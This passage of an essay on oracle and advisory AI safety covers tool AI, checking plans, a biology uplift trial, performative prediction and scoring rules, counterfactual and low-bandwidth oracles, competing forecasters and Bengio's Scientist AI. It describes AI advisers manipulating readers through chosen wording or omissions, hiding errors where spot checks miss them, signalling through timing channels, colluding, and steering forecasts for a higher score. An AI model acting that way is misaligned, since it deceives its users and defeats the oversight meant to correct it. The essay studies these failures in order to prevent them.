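Sotala's phrase "in control" is also ambiguous. A route planner that everyone follows determines where traffic goes, but it steers traffic only towards short journeys. An adviser gains influence when people habitually defer to it. Whether that influence is dangerous depends on whether the adviser's recommendations are mistaken and whether something in its training has made it use the influence. People who have kept their skills can also take decisions back, for example after an obvious mistake. The scenario is worst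 in fields where nobody has practised deciding without the machine for years, or where its mistakes are not obvious.

### Plans that nobody can check

So far, a more careful reader would have helped. In 2012 Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about what happens if careful reading isn't enough.

In Karnofsky's case for tool AI, a tool and an agent can both start by working out from their data which action would do best by some measure, such as the shortest driving time. The agent would then take that action, while the tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives that also score well. If the tool has misunderstood what people want, they should be able to see this in the display before anything happens.

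Yudkowsky replied a few weeks later. His main objection was that Google Maps makes this look easier than it is, because anybody can judge a driving route by looking at it. A larger plan has far more consequences than any display could hold, so the program has to select which ones to show. To select well, it needs an accurate model of what its readers care about, and getting a machine to model those concerns and act in line with them was the original problem.

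Suppose the bookkeeper asks for a plan to cut the firm's supply costs by a tenth. The program suggests paying every supplier 60 days later and lists the expected savings. Its statements are all true, but it doesn't mention that the smallest supplier will run out of cash in the meantime, because nobody told it that this mattered. The bookkeeper may notice the omission if she knows the supplier well, but a plan for a national health service would involve thousands of such suppliers, too many for one person to know well.

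Displaying a plan also affects the reader, so a program that searches for the best outcome could in principle search over displays as well as plans, and pick the wording most likely to get a plan accepted. Some predictions come true because someone announces them. Designers can avoid much of this by having one part of the program find the plan and another part report it without regard to how the reader will react. Google Maps works this way. It is harder to be confident that a language model does, because the same network finds the answer and phrases it, and people's approval of the phrasing may have shaped its training.

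The argument resumed in 2021, when Yudkowsky's institute (by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published a long written exchange between him and Richard Ngo, a researcher in AI safety, about whether the danger lies in a plan or in its execution. Ngo was more hopeful about systems that could work out how to reach a hypothetical goal without having any drive to reach it. Yudkowsky thought that most of the danger lay in the search for a plan. He argued that a system able to find plans that defeat every obstacle, including human resistance, contains the dangerous machinery whether or not it executes them, and that the result is much the same if people carry out such a plan for it.

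Yudkowsky is right that a harmful plan stays harmful when people execute it faithfully, but he gives too little weight to what a system loses when it can't follow through. An agent that meets an obstacle can keep trying other approaches. A printed plan can't adapt when a bookkeeper abandons it halfway or a supplier complains. People also execute plans slowly, and at each step they learn something about where the plan is leading. This protection weakens if they keep returning to the system to ask what to do next, because it can then use what they report to adjust the plan. The protection fails if the first step that reveals the harm is already irreversible.

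How much the reader can do therefore depends on how hard plans are to check, which varies enormously by subject. For some problems, checking is far easier than solving. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 could take more than 20 trial divisions by hand. Checking the answer, 83 times 97, takes one multiplication, and the check works whether the adviser who gave the answer was honest or scheming. Formal mathematical proofs are also easy to check. A small program can verify every step, as one did for the busy beaver proof, and it can be far less capable than whoever found the proof. People still have to check that the theorem's formal statement matches what they meant.

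Policy advice is among the hardest kinds to check. To check a plan for reforming a pension system, a government has to predict how millions of people will respond over decades, which is the same difficult task it wanted the adviser to do. A trial in one region would help, but it would take years and would mean carrying out part of the plan. Even afterwards, nobody could observe what would have happened without the reform.

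Biological designs fall somewhere in between, because a laboratory can test whether a molecule does what its designer intended but can't test for every other effect it might have. In the trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), novices in a laboratory asked language models to help them select DNA fragments. The models frequently got the sequences and reagents wrong, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise such errors. Yet the participants could submit the finished DNA for sequencing and learn within 24 hours whether it matched the target. This check was easy because the correct sequence was known in advance, whereas a truly new design has no reference sequence.

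Dividing up a plan makes it even harder to check. Krook compares an AI agent that hires people through online job platforms to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each member of the team only what they need to know. The people hired may not realise they are taking part in a crime. An agent that can pay people has an actuator, so it isn't purely advisory. But a large organisation that follows an adviser's plan also divides up the work, and each department may see only a harmless part.

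Defenders of tool AI can reply that spot checks or a second opinion would be enough, without anyone checking the whole plan. This works well against carelessness, but spot checks are likely to miss a single harmful step. If 50 steps in a plan of 1,000 contain mistakes, a reader who examines 60 steps at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one, and will then distrust the rest. If only one step is harmful, the same check has a 6% chance of finding it. The chance is lower still if the system that wrote the plan can predict which steps the reader will examine.

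Karnofsky's display is therefore a real safeguard for questions whose answers are easy to verify and for plans that people can carry out in small, reversible steps. It is a weak safeguard for large plans in fields where the system knows much more than its readers, and people would most want a superhuman adviser for those plans.

### Accurate advice for people who mean harm

None of these checks helps if the reader wants to cause harm. A system that truthfully explains how a poison works gives the same explanation to a toxicologist and a murderer. The murderer has no reason to reject it, and making the system more accurate makes the explanation more useful to the murderer.

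Developers and governments have worried most about this risk in biology, and Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of it. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience free use of a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks modelled the main steps in producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. Half of the participants could use the internet but not language models. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

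The main result showed no significant difference between the groups. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some of the necessary skills, such as keeping cultures sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are apparently easier to learn from a demonstration than from a description.

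The trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but so few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds. The group with models did better on most intermediate measures. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. That range is consistent with modest help, no effect or a slight hindrance, but it makes a very large effect unlikely.

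The trial used models from mid-2025, with a few newer ones added in its last weeks. Later models are much more capable, so the result is a baseline for that summer and gives no reassurance about the models of late 2026. The participants were also novices working alone on separate tasks, and they did not have to obtain materials or complete a whole project. A trained biologist would find some of this work easier and would be better at noticing a model's errors, so a malicious one could make better use of its good advice.

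The trial does show that a person has to carry out the advice, and that this can be a substantial obstacle. A model that outperforms experts on written questions may still fail to make its user competent. The obstacle is much smaller if the harmful product is text or code, because the user only needs to copy it.

Developers can restrict who gets an answer, or train the model to refuse some questions. These measures can fail when a user lies about who they are or splits a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts. They don't conflict with honesty, since an adviser can decline to explain a poison without saying anything false about it.

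### Harm with and without an aim

In most of these cases the system wasn't trying to harm anyone. The pathology software made ordinary mistakes, Chail's chatbot gave him the agreement he wanted, and the models in the biology trial did what their users asked. Systems like these can do a lot of damage if enough people use them, but they don't hide their errors from testers, so a developer who measures the error rate can expect a similar rate later on similar questions. Better training, closer checking and limits on access should each reduce the harm.

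A system with an aim of its own might make fewer errors in total and still be more dangerous, because it could put them where readers are least likely to look. It could steer even a reader who verified every sentence, without lying, by choosing which true facts to mention or which of several good plans to list first. It could also give excellent advice for years while its readers gradually stopped checking, and test results from those years would be weak evidence of what it would do later. A second opinion would help only if the second system did not share the aim, which is not safe to assume given that agents passed messages to one another during OpenAI's evaluation.

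In principle, a developer could test an AI adviser's honesty by keeping the facts of a question fixed and varying the reader. An honest adviser might use simpler words for a beginner, but it should recommend the same treatment to a gullible patient as to a suspicious one. If the recommendation changes with what the reader is likely to notice or accept, something in the system is selecting answers for their effect on people.

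Sycophantic models already tell people who have behaved badly that they behaved well, because people like hearing it. Training that rewards users' approval is enough to produce this behavior, even if the model has no plan that extends beyond the conversation, and Cheng and colleagues found that users do approve of it.

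## Predictions that change what they predict

A developer could grade an adviser only on whether its forecasts come true, not on users' approval. This would remove the reward for flattery, but it could still reward influence, because a forecast can help cause the event it describes.

Suppose the bookkeeper asks how likely her smallest supplier is to go out of business this year. If the answer is 60%, she moves her orders elsewhere, and the supplier loses a customer it badly needed. If the answer is 5%, she keeps ordering, and the supplier probably survives. Either answer makes itself more accurate. A *performative prediction* changes the probability of the event it predicts. A system whose only goal is accuracy can improve its accuracy by choosing which of these predictions to make.

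### Grading a forecast

A *scoring rule* turns a probability forecast and the eventual outcome into a grade. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work mostly with the quadratic score:

S(p, i) = 2p_i − ||p||²

Here p is the list of announced probabilities, one for each possible outcome, p_i is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome i that happened, and ||p||² is the sum of the squared probabilities. If a weather forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of a dry day, the sum of squares is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. She scores 2 × 0.70 − 0.58 = 0.82 if it rains and 2 × 0.30 − 0.58 = 0.02 if it stays dry.

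Subtracting the squares removes the benefit of exaggerating. If the chance of rain really is 70%, the honest forecast scores 0.58 on average, a forecast of 90% scores 0.50, and a forecast of 100% scores 0.40. Under a *proper scoring rule*, no forecast scores better on average than the honest one, and under a strictly proper rule every other forecast scores worse. Developers already use a strictly proper rule when they train language models to predict text. The model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to whatever came next.

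Honesty pays in this example because announcing rain doesn't cause any. For an event that either happens or doesn't, the average quadratic score splits into two parts that show what goes wrong otherwise. If the forecaster announces a probability p and the actual probability is q, the average score is

q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The last term penalizes error. The rest measures how predictable the event is, from 0.5 for a coin toss to 1 for a certainty. A weather forecaster can raise her score only by reducing her error, because her forecasts don't change q. A forecaster whose audience reacts to the forecast can also raise the score by making the event more predictable.

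### A forecast that causes a bank run

In an example by Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast when deciding whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper prints a probability p, the actual probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

A *fixed point* is a prediction that stays correct after someone announces it, which here means that f(p) = p. This happens when one of the three brackets is zero, at 10%, 60% and 90%. The newspaper could honestly print either a 10% or a 90% risk of a bank run. If it prints 10%, most depositors stay calm and the risk is 10%, but if it prints 90%, they rush to the bank and the risk is 90%.

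Economists once argued about whether a public forecast of human behaviour can be right, given that people react to it. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, with showing in 1954 that a correct forecast exists. For a yes-or-no event, this is true if the actual probability changes without sudden jumps as the announced probability rises from 0 to 100%. The actual probability can't be below the announced one at 0% or above it at 100%, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

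Even when an honest forecast exists, it may not be the one that scores best. The table gives the average quadratic score for five forecasts that the newspaper's AI could make.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance once readers react | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A forecaster gets its highest score by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is 5.4 percentage points too high, but the error lowers the score by only 0.006, and the announcement makes the outcome almost as predictable as it can be. The newspaper could have printed 10% and been exactly right, but a forecaster that maximises its score makes a run more than nine times as likely as that.

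The scoring rule does not favour bank runs. A quiet bank is as predictable as a failing one, so forecasts of 10% and 90% score the same. Forecasting a certain run scores best because the depositors' behaviour is slightly asymmetric. A forecast of 0% still leaves an 8.1% chance of a run, while a forecast of 100% leaves only a 5.4% chance of no run. With slightly different depositors, a forecast of 0% would have scored best, but it would not have been honest either.

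### How common the problem is

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such examples don't require a specially chosen formula. For any strictly proper scoring rule that meets some technical smoothness conditions, if the audience's reaction is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being a fixed point. The theorem covers forecasts that give every outcome a probability strictly between 0 and 100%.

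Suppose the AI announces 9% instead of the honest forecast of 10%, and the actual risk falls to about 9.6%. The outcome becomes slightly more predictable, which adds about 0.006 to the score, while the error lowers it by less than 0.0001. For small shifts, the gain from steering outweighs the penalty because the gain grows in proportion to the shift, while the penalty grows with the square of the error. For a yes-or-no event, a small shift away from a fixed point fails to raise the score only if it would leave the outcome unaffected or if the chances are exactly even.

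Even when only one honest forecast is available, the forecaster can still score better by giving a different one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for every strictly proper scoring rule, this happens with some audiences that dampen whatever the forecaster announces, which leaves only one fixed point, meaning a forecast that is accurate once announced.

The error has an upper limit that depends on how strongly the audience reacts to the forecast. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, the limit is half the maximum rate at which the actual probability changes with the announced one. If moving the forecast by 10 percentage points never moves the actual risk by more than 1 point, the best-scoring forecast is at most 5 points off. In simulations with two outcomes and linear reactions, the largest errors reached this limit whenever the rate was one half or less.

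The simulations with five outcomes used 948 randomly generated reactions. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. This is a straight-line distance across all five probabilities, so 0.10 could mean that one outcome's probability is 7 percentage points too high and another's is 7 points too low. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that errors of more than 5 to 10% are common in their toy setting. These figures aren't estimates for real forecasts, because random reactions aren't a model of any actual audience, and most forecasts probably have much less influence than these did.

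But the size of the error is a poor measure of the harm. The bank forecast changed the outcome by far more than its error of only 5.4 points, and a newspaper that checked its AI's record would still find it fairly accurate.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) mentions the worst case other researchers have imagined, in which a very powerful predictor prefers dead humans to live ones because the dead are easier to predict. This requires a system whose answers can bring about almost anything, and the forecasts considered here are nowhere near that powerful. The milder version requires only that people react to forecasts, which then nudge inflation, policing or medical treatment towards whatever is easiest to forecast.

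Forecasts can also defeat themselves. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) compares two simple models of how forecasts influence events. In one, the actual probability moves towards the forecast. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and any forecast pulls the actual probability a fifth of the way towards itself. The honest forecast is 70%, but under the quadratic score the best one is about 77%, which raises the actual chance to about 71%. In the other model, confident forecasts make the event less certain, as when supporters of a candidate who seems sure to win stay at home. Because less certain events are harder to predict, the best-scoring forecast is then more cautious than the forecaster's belief.

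### When training rewards steering

So far the forecaster has picked whichever announcement scores best. Whether a real system learns to do this depends on seemingly minor details of its training.

Suppose the newspaper's AI forecasts runs at thousands of similar banks and starts by announcing 50% for each. It could be trained by nudging its forecast up a little whenever a run happens and down a little whenever one doesn't. At an announced 50%, runs happen only 47.6% of the time, so the downward nudges outweigh the upward ones and the forecast slowly falls until they balance at 10%. A system that started at 70% would climb to 90% instead. This kind of training treats each outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it, so the system ends up giving an honest forecast, but its arbitrary starting point determines which one.

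Another way is trial and error. The AI tries many forecasts, and training reinforces the ones that earn the highest average score. It settles on 100%, which earns 0.892. Both methods use the same scoring rule and the same depositors, but trial and error credits each forecast with the outcomes it produced, a difference Oesterheld and colleagues work out in an appendix. Learning from events that the system's own answers influenced is therefore risky mainly when training compares forecasts together with their consequences, as many kinds of reinforcement learning do.

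A system trained only on historical records has had no chance to profit from steering, because nothing it outputs can change what happened in 1998. Hudson lists several ways that the problem could appear anyway:

- The system may search. If it works out the likely score of each possible answer, including how people would react, and then gives the best one, it steers without ever having practised.
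- Selection can do what training didn't. A developer who runs ten versions of a forecaster and keeps the one with the best live record will tend to keep one that steers, and so will a market in which the forecaster with the best record gets the customers.
- A habit learned from old data may generalise badly. In training, a system that aims for a high score and one that aims to describe the world behave identically, and the difference appears only once its forecasts have an audience.

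Selection is probably the easiest of these to overlook, because it looks like good practice. A firm that buys forecasts would naturally ask for a track record, but it can't tell from the record alone how much of the accuracy came from foresight and how much from influence. Developers who try many training settings and keep those that produce the best live scores can also reintroduce the reward for steering, even though each training run avoids it.

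These results concern single forecasts, but the oracle that Genewein and colleagues imagined could also gain by influencing which questions people ask. LawZero's approach to all of these problems is *consequence-invariant training*, in which no training signal depends on the effects of a model's deployed answers. The remedies below are narrower, and most change what the forecaster's score depends on.

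### Better scores, and audits

The obvious fix is a scoring rule that still rewards honesty when forecasts have influence. Oesterheld and colleagues show that such rules exist for events with two outcomes. If the designer knows a limit on the forecast's influence, she can choose a rule that makes the error as small as she likes.

The drawback is that a rule that guarantees very small errors has to punish the same mistake far more heavily at some probabilities than at others, and this imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With a human expert, this might mean paying millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI trained this way might become bad at forecasting the probabilities where mistakes are punished lightly. For events with three or more possible outcomes, guaranteeing very small errors is impossible, because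 no proper scoring rule can push the error below a certain size, which is roughly proportional to the forecast's influence when that influence is small.

Even under a rule with tiny errors, the forecaster still prefers some honest answers to others. In the bank example, it would favour either the lowest or the highest fixed point, depending on the rule. A designer who chose the wrong rule would have an AI that reliably and truthfully announces a 90% chance of a run.

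Chan considers auditing the forecaster, much as a court might demand a bank's internal documents, and penalizing it for misreporting. Under a strictly proper score, a bigger penalty brings the best forecast closer to the honest one, but the two are equal only when the chances are even or the outcome is certain. In the example with the 70% event, a moderate penalty might bring the best forecast down from 77% to 73%. Dropping the score altogether does work in Chan's model. The forecaster then gets a fixed salary and loses money only when an audit catches it misreporting, so it can gain only by avoiding the penalty.

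This arrangement is sensible for a human economist, but as Chan admits, it's less clear what it would mean for an AI, because there is no obvious equivalent of fining an AI. The auditor also has to know what the honest forecast would have been, and anyone who knows that has much less need for the forecaster.

### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

In *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which is scored only on answers that nobody reads, so readers' reactions cannot affect its score.

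For the newspaper it could work like this:

1. The AI writes its forecast and seals it before anyone looks.
2. A random draw, which the AI can't predict, decides what happens next. Suppose that in one case out of 20 the forecast stays sealed and the newspaper prints nothing.
3. In those cases, a simple program waits to see whether the bank suffers a run, opens the forecast and grades it with a proper scoring rule. No person reads it before the outcome is known.
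4. In the other 19 cases, the newspaper prints the forecast and the AI gets no score at all.

Only the sealed forecasts are scored, and they can't influence depositors. If the chance of a run is 30% when the newspaper prints nothing, the best-scoring forecast is 30%. A manipulative message to the editor would gain nothing, because he never sees it in the cases that are scored.

The newspaper must go without a forecast one time in 20, even on days when it most wants one, and the AI learns from only a twentieth of its answers. Sealing forecasts less often gives the newspaper more of them but slows the AI's learning. The program also needs an outcome it can check by itself, such as whether a run happened or what a share cost on Friday. It can't grade an answer to the bookkeeper's request for a way to cut supply costs, because nobody can observe how well an unread plan would have worked.

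The seal can also fail if the editor gets no answer and asks another copy of the same AI. Readers may then react to the second copy's forecast, so the first copy's score again depends on an answer that people read. The arrangement also assumes that the AI aims for a high score. A system that learned some other aim in training could pursue it in the 19 printed cases, where its answers aren't scored.

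Heitzig's more basic objection is that a counterfactual question asks what would happen if nobody learned the answer, but the person asking knows that she will learn it. In the bank example, the AI correctly answers that the risk would be 30% if nobody saw the prediction. Once the newspaper prints that figure, some depositors relax and the actual risk falls to 24.6%, so the printed figure overstates the risk readers face.

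How much this matters depends on the question. The chance that a molecule binds to a protein is the same whether or not a chemist reads the forecast, so the counterfactual answer is also the actual one. The two answers are also close enough when one small customer asks about a very large company. The objection is strongest for public forecasts about people, where the forecast strongly influences the outcome and steering would do the most damage.

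### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rorke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, can only pick one answer from a list that people write in advance. They leave out anything that would be dangerous to hear. Choosing from 1,024 options conveys 10 bits of information (2¹⁰ = 1,024), little more than one letter of ordinary computer text, which takes 8 bits. By the same count, the 294-word replies that outdid elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments contain roughly 14,000 bits.

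A single letter leaves little room for a persuasive speech or disguised malicious code. The system can still be useful to someone who knows the possible answers. It would need only 3 bits to tell the bookkeeper which of her eight overdue suppliers to pay first, and about 10 to tell a doctor which of 1,000 known drugs to test first.

The main drawback is that someone must think of the right answer beforehand. That excludes most questions people would want a superhuman adviser to answer, such as how to cure a disease that no known drug affects. The limit also applies to each answer separately, so a hundred questions let the system send 1,000 bits. The count is accurate only if the system conveys nothing beyond its choice. A system that can choose when to reply can also send information through its timing, a channel of the kind Lampson described, and people would have to close that channel by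 releasing every answer at a fixed time.

A short list is much better at stopping persuasion than at stopping performative prediction. Suppose the newspaper lets its AI choose from just 11 forecasts (0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%), which limits each answer to less than 4 bits. All the options look harmless and some are honest, but 100% still scores highest, so a score-maximising AI picks it and the run becomes 94.6% likely. Influence depends on what readers do with an answer, so even a single word such as "sell" can be influential. It therefore makes sense to combine a short list, which limits what the system can convey, with sealed grading, which removes the reward for steering.

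### Making forecasters compete

A forecast affects the bank through what people do after reading it, so one could instead ask for a separate forecast for each thing they might do. For example, a regulator could ask how likely the bank is to survive if she lends it money, and how likely if she doesn't. Once she has fixed the action, the forecast can no longer influence the outcome.

The AI can still influence which action the regulator takes. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed this in 2010 with an example that Hudson repeats and that fits the regulator's case. Suppose the bank has a 50% chance of surviving with the loan and a 25% chance without it. If the AI reports both numbers honestly, the regulator makes the loan, and the AI's average quadratic score is 0.5. If the AI instead claims that the loan would give the bank only a 20% chance, the regulator withholds it, which halves the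 bank's chance of surviving. The AI's forecast of 25% without the loan is accurate, so its average score is 0.625. The false forecast doesn't lower that score, because the regulator never makes the loan and so nobody finds out what it would have done.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can solve this problem with a single forecaster if the regulator always takes the action that looks best. A rule that rewarded the forecaster for outcomes the regulator likes could avoid this. But then she would have to write down how much she values every possible outcome, a notoriously hard problem in AI safety.

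Hudson avoids the result by using two forecasters. Each one's score is its own quadratic score (or that of another suitable proper rule) minus the other's, so the two always sum to zero. Making the world more predictable raises both forecasters' scores before subtraction by the same amount, so a forecaster can come out ahead only by being more accurate than the other.

The simplest rule for handling disagreement is for the regulator to believe the more favourable forecast for each action, then take the action that looks best. Suppose one AI again claims a 20% chance of survival with the loan while the other honestly reports 50%. The regulator believes the 50% and makes the loan. The honest AI's ordinary score averages 0.50 and the dishonest one's 0.32, so after the subtraction the dishonest AI has lost 0.18. If both AIs told the same lie, either could gain 0.18 by switching to the truth.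 An AI that made a bad action look best by giving an overly favourable forecast would also lose, because the regulator would take that action and the outcome would expose the error.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, where neither forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the regulator takes her best action and both forecasts for that action are honest. Among rules that treat all forecasters, all actions and all outcomes alike, only zero-sum competition achieves this. Honest conditional forecasts are therefore unlikely to arise by luck from some other training method.

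The guarantee is weaker for forecasts about actions she rejects, because honesty about them neither raises nor lowers the forecasters' reward. If she wants reliable forecasts for those actions too, she has to occasionally take one at random, though Hudson shows that she can exclude any she would never be willing to risk.

The actions must also be specified in enough detail. In one of Hudson's examples, a professor asks which restaurant to choose for lunch but doesn't specify the dish. A forecast that he won't enjoy the meal could still lead him to order something cheap, and so come true. Adding detail multiplies the options, but the forecasters can compare them in groups, halving the list each time, to find the best of 1,024 actions in 10 comparisons.

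The practical evidence for this comes from small neural networks in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson deliberately trained them in a way that rewarded influencing the decision. Without competition, the networks became more accurate about the actions that the simulated user chose, but their accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an early improvement, and the user's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy across all actions and the user's results both kept improving. Competition also stopped manipulation by networks that had already learned it. When the competing forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than simply removing the reward for manipulation.

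The theory assumes that all the forecasters know the same things. Suppose instead that one AI knows much more than its rival about what happens without the loan, and they are equally well informed about what happens with it. It would win by a wider margin if the regulator withheld the loan, so it again has a reason to steer her. Using two copies of one model avoids most of this problem, but competition between them can't reveal the blind spots they share. Competition would also fail if the two had a common aim that mattered more to them than their scores.

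### Reporting a range

Heitzig worries about an AI choosing between several honest answers. If forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true, an AI that picks one is deciding the bank's future, and whatever makes it prefer one could become a hidden goal. His June 2026 proposal removes this choice by having the AI report a set of probabilities determined by a fixed rule. He doesn't try to stop forecasts from having influence, since people consult an adviser in order to act on what they learn.

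The rule asks for the smallest set C that satisfies

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}

The set must contain exactly those probabilities that could result if readers adopted the whole set, or any part of it, as their forecast. The parts include the empty set, which stands for giving no answer, so the reported set always contains the probability of the event without any forecast. A reader who narrows the set and acts on the narrower version also can't make the report false.

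If the AI may report only a continuous range, the calculation is simple if two conditions hold. A higher forecast must never lower the actual probability, and every range must contain at least one number that would provoke at least as strong a reaction on its own as the whole range would. The AI starts with the probability when nobody gets a forecast and works out what the probability would become if it announced that number. It then repeats the step with each result until the number stops changing. The range it reports runs from the first number to the last.

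If the bank has a 30% chance of a run when the newspaper prints nothing, the sequence goes 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 13% and on down towards 10%. The newspaper would report a risk between 10% and 30%. (The bank formula slightly violates the first condition for forecasts below 1%, but the calculation never reaches them.) If the starting risk had been 70%, the range would have been 70% to 90%, and in both cases the AI has no choice to make.

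The drawback is that the answers can be vague. Heitzig works through the case of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, where forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true and the chance without a forecast is 40%. When he allows any set as an answer, the rule gives a block from 10% to about 26% with scattered points up to 40%, which would be hard to explain to an investor. This set also leaves out 80% and 90%. A variant that includes every self-fulfilling number gives a range from 10% to 90%, which the founder could have guessed herself. People have to choose between the two versions before they ask.

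The rule still requires some trust in the AI, because the AI must estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, and only the estimate for the answer it does give can be checked. An AI with an aim of its own could bias the untested estimates so that the rule produced the range it preferred. Heitzig wants a separate search procedure to select the answer, so that the network making the estimates learns only from its accuracy. He lists how to estimate untested reactions as an open question. So far the proposal consists of proofs and small calculations, and nobody has trained a forecaster on it.

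He is right that a counterfactual answer describes the wrong world for a reader who wants to know her bank's prospects after the newspaper has printed a forecast. But the editor has to decide whether to print a forecast at all, so he needs to know both that the risk is 30% if he prints nothing and that it falls if he prints 30%. The counterfactual oracle tells him the first of these, and it gets no reward for frightening his readers.

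## Training a predictor that has no goals of its own

Sealed grading and competing forecasters change what earns a forecaster a good score. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award and directs LawZero's research, wants to train a predictor that never gets a score for anything that happens after it answers. He thinks both usual stages of training can give a language model goals that no developer chose. The model first learns to imitate text that people wrote in pursuit of their own goals, so it may pick up human drives such as self-preservation. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for answers that people like. Bengio once showed a meeting of reinforcement learning researchers a slide with only the words "Reinforcement learning is evil", he told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast.

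Bengio calls his alternative *Scientist AI*. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) sketched it without equations in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their design combined a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions using those theories. They hoped it would speed up research, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help people build more capable AI safely. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out a mathematical case for the central component, the predictor, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. By "disinterested" they mean that training gives the predictor no stake in what its predictions bring about.

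### One sentence from web page to answer

Bengio and colleagues take an example from the website of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². (This is how the society explains why things fall.)

In the first stage, called *contextualization*, software rewrites a claim as a record that somebody made it. One such record is that the Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s². The record is true even though the claim is false. The pipeline treats most text this way, including claims in scientific papers, and attaches the source and date. It states as plain fact only direct measurements, the outputs of programs that someone has run, and proven statements.

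In the second stage, a neural network learns to explain the records. A component called the *Explainer* generates explanations, in ordinary language, of why the society might have written a given claim. One explanation must always be that the claim is true. Another might be that the society's members share a mistaken belief. The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training favours explanations that also fit the other records.

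The target for these probabilities is the *Bayesian posterior*. This is what an ideal reasoner would believe after starting from some initial probabilities (the prior) and taking account of all the data. For a statement y in a context x, the target is

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n)

where D_n is the dataset of n records and P_0 is the prior, which favours theories with short descriptions.

Suppose that, given everything else in the data, the society's claim has a probability of one in a million. Suppose also that the society would have a 99% chance of publishing the claim if it were true and a 90% chance if it were false. Finding it in the FAQ then raises its probability by only a tenth, to 1.1 in a million. If a thousand websites copy the FAQ, and would have done so whether or not the claim was true, the copies don't change the probability. The probability was so low to begin with because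 of measurements. A flat Earth accelerating upward would make gravity equally strong everywhere, but instruments measure about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles.

An ordinary language model learns from the same page that the sentence is likely to follow certain kinds of text. Bengio said in the interview that such a model would start claiming the Earth is flat if it read this often enough. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that current models mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio conceded this but argued that models still reproduce mistaken beliefs that most people share, such as common prejudices.

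In the third stage, a user asks whether the Earth is accelerating upward. The scaffold queries the predictor in the form reserved for facts and gets back a probability close to zero. Before releasing that number, the scaffold applies the *guardrail*, which compares the predictor's probability of some specified harm if the number is released with its probability if it isn't. Hearing that flat-Earth physics is wrong harms nobody, so the two probabilities match and the user gets the answer. If the user had asked how to build a bomb, the probabilities would have differed, and the scaffold would probably have returned a symbol meaning "no prediction".

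The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, defined as ln(p / (1 − p)) for a probability p, by some threshold or more. If harm has a 1% chance when the system stays silent and a 3% chance when it answers, the log-odds rise by about 1.12, so a threshold of 0.5 would block the answer. People have to choose both the threshold and which harm to guard against. The rule treats silence as the cautious option, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the rule needs separate analysis wherever silence is itself risky, as it might be in an emergency.

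### Separating what is true from what people say

Bengio and colleagues list requirements for the rewriting stage but don't give a finished algorithm. The line between facts and claims is hard to draw even in their own examples. They offer "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a verified fact, although nobody measures this directly, and elsewhere they say the pipeline should record scientific theories as claims people have made.

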